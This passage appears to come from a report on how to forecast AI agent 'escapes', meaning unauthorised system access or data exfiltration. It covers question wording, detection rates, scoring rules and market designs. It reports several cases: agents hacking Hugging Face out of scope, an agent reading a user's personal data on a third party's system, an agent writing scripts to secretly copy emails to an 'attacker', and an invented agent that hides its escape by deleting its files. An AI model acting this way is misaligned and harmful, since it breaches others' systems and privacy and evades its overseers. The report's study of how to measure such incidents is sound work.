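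Multiplying an attempt rate from one study by a success rate from another gives a misleading forecast. The 82 per cent attempt rate from the simulated bank and the 13 per cent success rate from the quiz multiply to about 11 per cent, but that figure describes no agent or barrier that anyone has tested. To predict outcomes in a new setting, a forecaster needs the attempt rate for similar tasks there and a measured rate at which such attempts get through the barrier in that setting.

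### One question in three forms

The sample question below defines an escape more narrowly than usual, to exclude trivial cases. An escape here means that an AI agent, without any person directing it to, either gets into someone else's computer system or account without permission or sends private data to an unauthorised recipient.

- Attempt: during 2026, will an AI agent carry out an action that would cause an escape if it worked?
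- Outcome: during 2026, will an AI agent escape?
- Report: by 30 June 2027, will the agent's developer, the victim or a government body publicly confirm that an AI agent escaped during 2026?

The resolver decides the attempt and outcome questions using the best evidence available on 30 June 2027. The table shows how the questions would resolve in each of four cases if that case had been the only one that year.

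| Case | Attempt | Outcome | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at Hugging Face, July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI agent with email scripts, October | No | No | No |
| Invented hidden escape, August | No, wrongly | No, wrongly | No, correctly |

The Hugging Face breach is now easy to resolve. METR's investigation found that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope" (quoted by Bouke), so even a resolver who required intent could answer yes, and OpenAI has confirmed that its models accessed other organisations' systems. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI did not yet know about the breach on 14 July, so it would have answered the attempt and outcome questions wrongly if they had closed that day.

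The Opus 4.6 case is harder to resolve, because the agent had tried to abandon its task and may not have been trying to escape. After failing to abandon the task, it read a user's personal information on a third party's system, according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic's prompt had not specified which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

A resolver who required an intention to escape could reasonably answer no to the attempt question and yes to the outcome question, which would record an escape without an attempt. The sample wording avoids this by covering only actions, such as using a stranger's password to enter a stranger's machine, which a resolver can check in the transcript. Bouke's model also counts the case as an escape, but it separately records that the agent tried to stop and the software prevented it. A plain yes would omit that detail, which matters to anyone deciding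 whether to fix the agent or the stop command.

Whether the email case counts as an attempt depends on where an attempt begins. It happened on 17 October 2026 in a training run, according to KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026), and OpenAI disclosed it on 18 November. The agent, an internal research model, was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, it replaced its record of the work with a summary, a routine way of saving space. The summary was accurate, but the agent then looked for a script about vehicle expenses that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed that a colleague had rebuilt the environment, and it wrote scripts that would add a hidden recipient to an expenses email.

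In its reasoning, the agent called this recipient an "attacker". According to an AI-assisted article, *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026), it also carried on after seeing its real task. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email, and OpenAI's automated monitoring found the case. OpenAI suspects, though it says it is uncertain, that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read.

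The sample attempt question resolves no, because writing the scripts could not by itself have sent anyone's email anywhere. A question writer could also count preparation, to catch dangerous plans early, and the word "attacker" would then make this case a strong candidate for a yes. The drawback is that agents write and discard a lot of code, and nobody knows whether this one would have run the scripts. The agent had not tested any barrier, so the case is not a stopped attempt either.

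OpenAI published a report, but it does not confirm an escape, so the report question also resolves no. A carelessly worded version asking whether OpenAI would "report a loss-of-control incident" might have resolved yes.

In the invented case, an agent in a training run finds a key to a university's cloud account, rents machines for two days and deletes its own files. The university pays the bill without checking it, and the developer later deletes its logs to save space. The true answer to the attempt and outcome questions is yes, but the resolver would answer no to both. Asking about attempts instead of outcomes doesn't help here, because nobody saw either. The report question would resolve correctly, but only because it covers whether an escape was reported, not whether one happened.

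### Combining the criteria

Paired questions ask about attempts and outcomes in the same group of runs. For example, a platform could ask what share of one developer's hacking evaluations in 2028 will include an escape attempt, and what share will include an escape. Suppose the developer carries out 10,000 runs a year, with these results:

| Year | Runs with an attempt | Runs with an escape | Share that got through |
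|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 2028 | 200 | 40 | 20% |

A forecaster with only the outcome question would learn that escapes had doubled. With both questions, the forecaster would also learn that attempts had halved and the share of attempts that succeeded had quadrupled, so the developer should look first at its barriers. The two questions can't show whether the barriers weakened or the agents stopped making clumsy attempts and kept making good ones.

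The larger obstacle is a lack of data. Of the 102 published agent-safety tests that Bouke audited, only 23 distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, and only 11 of these keep a scored record of the difference. The 102 tests also count attempts in 17 different units, from a single tool call to a minute of running time. Whoever writes the question would have to fix the unit in advance and get the developer to publish counts of both blocked and successful attempts. Even then, hidden escapes would make the share of successful attempts look too low.

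Pairing an outcome question with a report question is easier to arrange. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of an escape in a given year and a 20 per cent chance of a confirmed one expects no confirmation in a third of the years with an escape. A user can then see whether a low forecast of a confirmed escape reflects confidence in the barriers or doubt that anyone would find out. Only the report question can be resolved reliably, so the platform would have no good way to score the gap between the two forecasts.

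For cases like the email scripts, an author can replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. The levels might be preparation, attempt, escape and escape with harm, and forecasters would give a probability that the worst case of the year reaches each one. The October case would count as preparation, and the failed hack on the Department of Education's site would count as an attempt if investigators confirmed an AI agent was responsible. Resolvers would have fewer all-or-nothing disputes, but they would still have to decide where each level starts. A hidden escape would still not appear on the scale.

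A question can also resolve on the findings of an audit rather than on what a company decides to publish. Independent reviewers would search a random sample of a developer's runs, using a definition written in advance. This keeps the amount of searching constant from year to year, so a change in the result is more likely to reflect a change in the agents or barriers.

Detecting rare escapes would require a very large sample. In its first search, Anthropic found escapes at a rate of one in 23,500 runs. At that rate, reviewers who checked 10,000 runs would have about a 35 per cent chance of seeing at least one, assuming they recognised every escape, and would need to check about 70,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Attempts are more common, so a question about them could be resolved with a smaller sample, provided that the developer logs them and lets outsiders read the logs.

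## Forecasting outcomes that may never be verified

A forecaster who accurately estimates the chance that an agent escapes can still score badly, because that chance can be very different from the chance that a question about the escape resolves yes.

### The event and the resolution

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent escapes in a given year. If one does, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone finds and reports it before the question closes. If none does, there is a 1 per cent chance that a false report produces a yes anyway. In 1,000 such years, 100 have an escape and people find 20 of them. False reports add 9 more yeses from the 900 years without an escape. The question resolves yes in 29 years out of 1,000, or 2.9 per cent of the time. As a formula,

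P(yes) = p × d + (1 − p) × f,

where *p* is the chance of an escape, *d* the detection probability and *f* the chance of a false report.

A question that resolves no should barely change the forecaster's estimate. Of the 971 years that resolve no, 80 had an escape, so the probability of an escape falls only from 10 to 8.2 per cent. If an escape had a 90 per cent chance of being detected, the probability would fall to about 1.1 per cent. A yes is not conclusive either, since 9 of the 29 years that resolve yes do so because of false reports.

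| Detection probability | Question resolves yes | Chance of an escape after a no | Chance of an escape after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 9.6% | 36% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 8.2% | 69% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 1.1% | 91% |

Anyone who uses a forecast has to work backwards from the chance of a reported escape to the chance of an actual one. If a prediction market puts a yes at 2.9 per cent, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a false report when no escape has happened, the chance of an escape is 21 per cent if people detect 10 per cent of escapes, but only 3.9 per cent if they detect 50 per cent. A regulator who read the 2.9 per cent as the chance of an escape would be assuming that people detect every escape and never report a false one.

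### What a good track record rewards

Many platforms use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a yes counting as 1 and a no as 0. Lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving their probability that the question will resolve yes.

Two hypothetical forecasters answer a long series of questions like the one above. One always gives 10 per cent, the true chance of an escape, and the other always gives 2.9 per cent.

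| Forecast | Expected score against the resolutions | Expected score against what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.033 | 0.090 |
| 2.9% | 0.028 | 0.095 |

The second forecaster scores better on the platform, but would score worse than the first if anyone could check the truth. The second also looks well calibrated, meaning that events given a 3 per cent chance happen about 3 per cent of the time, while the first seems to exaggerate the danger threefold. The scoring is fair if everyone understands that the forecasts are about how the platform resolves the questions, but it can mislead people who use the scores to decide whom to believe about escapes.

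Short records favour low forecasts even more. Ten such questions have a 75 per cent chance of all resolving "no", in which case a forecaster who said zero every time would get a perfect score. If the ten cases are independent, there would still be a 58 per cent chance that at least one of those "no" resolutions was wrong.

Forecasts that give events low probabilities can score well even when no events are hidden. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, about threats to humanity. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute analysed the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple prediction of no change, partly because many questions concerned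 unlikely events that did not occur. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the scores gave little indication of whose long-term estimates to trust.

### When nobody is left to pay

Some events would prevent a forecaster from being paid for predicting them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check. In one example, a manager wants to know the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays for the forecast only after the quarter ends, the forecaster should answer zero whatever the risk, because a bankrupt firm will not pay.

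The same problem would affect a market on an open escape so destructive that nobody could resolve the question or pay the winners. A "yes" share would be worthless because it loses if there is no escape, and nobody can collect if there is one. The price would stay near zero even if every trader feared an escape. If the escape were milder and the platform had an even chance of surviving it, someone who puts the probability of escape at 10 per cent should pay at most 5 cents for a share that pays a dollar.

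Track records also suffer from survivorship bias here. People can compile them only if the catastrophe has not happened, and in that case the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability will have scored best.

According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to reduce the problem by paying participants mostly for persuasive arguments, predictions of intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and guesses about what other participants would say. A question about open escapes could have intermediate steps too, such as an agent that keeps running on rented machines for a week after its developer tries to stop it. But someone would have to find that agent before a question about it could resolve yes.

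### Reciprocal scoring

An organiser can also pay forecasters to predict each other's answers, so that the question never has to resolve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method of that name, in which the organiser divides forecasters with strong records into separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for scenarios too distant to score in the usual way.

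Forecasters who expect the other group to look hard for the truth should do the same, since that is the best way to guess what the others will find. But forecasters could also settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues describe three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each answer is stable, because anyone who changes theirs alone loses the prize. If all three know that one of them always does the careful work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, only 500 million is stable.

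Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities that would become known within weeks, including the oil price and the temperature in New York. They offered one group a prize for the most accurate forecasts and another a prize for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups did almost equally well, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which also covered how people judged the range of possible values, the group predicting the panel's forecasts did slightly worse than the group predicting the actual values.

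Lehmann points out that this differed slightly from the proposed method. The participants were predicting the forecasts of an elite panel rather than those of another group like their own, and they may have trusted the panel to be close to the truth. The panel's own prize also depended on the real results. If escapes stayed hidden, neither group's forecasts could be checked against real results.

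The second study was closer to real use. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They also forecast total deaths, which could later be checked. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September.

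These misses show that two independent teams can agree closely and both be wrong. They do not show that reciprocal scoring made the forecasts worse, since other projections for 2020 were similar and the teams' ranking of policies could still be right. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted sometimes reporting something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15 per cent.

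Private information is a bigger problem when forecasting escapes. Karger and colleagues address it by using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent. But an engineer who has seen an unpublished escape in a company's logs knows something the other team cannot look up. Reciprocal scoring would reward that engineer for forecasting as if the escape had never happened.

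A respected panel can also share a mistake. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. The specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. If the prize had gone to whoever came closest to the superforecasters, a specialist would have gained by moving towards their less accurate forecast.

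*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* describes a test that scored each language model's forecast against a combined forecast from other models, which was adjusted to be more confident. These scores correlated strongly with scores based on the real outcomes, but researchers can check that correlation only on questions that resolve. Models trained on the same public record, which omits hidden escapes, could produce similar estimates of escapes that are all far too low.

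### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays out on its own last forecast. Participants arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast the market has a small, fixed chance of closing, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast then stands in for the truth, and most participants earn or lose money according to whether they moved the market towards it:

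payment = r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)),

where *q₀* is the previous forecast, *q* the participant's own and *r* the final one. Suppose the market multiplies this by $100, and a participant raises the probability of an escape from 5 to 10 per cent. If the final forecast is 12 per cent, the participant gains about $3.56. If it falls back to 5 per cent, the participant loses about $1.67.

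The last participant should know the most, having seen all the earlier forecasts. Participants near the end could profit by skewing the final forecast, so the last few receive a flat fee instead. For earlier participants, enough new information arrives afterwards to undo any attempt to mislead. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then each participant's best strategy, provided the others are honest too.

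The proof assumes that participants are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and each bring some new evidence. Each person's evidence must also be independent of the others', given the true answer. Ordinary prediction markets also rely on most of these assumptions, but the assumptions fit forecasts of hidden escapes poorly. Most forecasters would read the same company reports. If nobody has evidence of a particular escape, adding participants adds no information about it, and the final forecast would be little more than the opinion they all started with.

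An ordinary prediction market eventually pays out on the actual outcome, so a trader who knows the price is wrong can wait for the result. A self-resolving market pays out on later participants' forecasts instead, so a trader who believes escapes are common but expects those participants to stay sceptical loses money by saying so. The design does remove the temptation for everyone to repeat the same forecast, because participants who do this add no improvement and so earn nothing.

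Srinivasan and colleagues offer only theory and call for experiments. The evidence is discouraging for peer prediction, an older method that also pays people for how their answers relate to other people's. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while people on a flat fee were more honest. The game was unusually easy to manipulate because it had two possible answers and many rounds. Honesty also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee. Lehmann judges the evidence for such methods "sparse and weak" overall and does not yet recommend them for policy or business.

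### Rulings by expert panels

A question can also resolve on the judgement of named experts. One question in the 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent. Relying on Bostrom avoids a long dispute over definitions, but forecasters have to predict his opinion as well as the technology. The question has not resolved yet, so it provides no evidence on how well such rulings work. Srinivasan and colleagues mention another version, which Freeman and others proposed in 2017. In it, "arbiters" vote on the outcome, and peer prediction gives them a reason to vote honestly.

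Unlike an ordinary resolver, a panel on escapes could read confidential logs, question engineers and settle disputed cases such as the Australian health portal. Even full transcripts do not guarantee a correct ruling, as the mistakes of Ivanov's AI judges showed, but human experts could at least explain their reasons and correct errors.

A panel could also give a probability instead of a yes or no. If its members initially thought an escape had a 10 per cent chance of happening, and knew that an escape had only a 20 per cent chance of being detected, they would lower their estimate to 8.2 per cent when none was detected. Forecasters who had said 10 per cent would then score better than those who had said 3, so their track records would no longer suffer. But a panel that started at 1 per cent would give 0.8 per cent on the same evidence. When detection is poor, the ruling mostly reflects what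 the panel's members already believed, so forecasters score best by finding out who they are.

A platform can limit this by paying for a few thorough investigations. Lehmann notes that honest forecasting remains the best strategy even if the organiser checks only some answers. A platform could therefore ask about 100 test environments and audit ten of them, picked at random after the forecasts are in. The choice has to be random because if the platform scored only environments where an escape had been discovered, forecasters would do best by predicting an escape every time. Random selection would give them a reason to consider what an audit would find in each environment, whatever the other forecasters believed.
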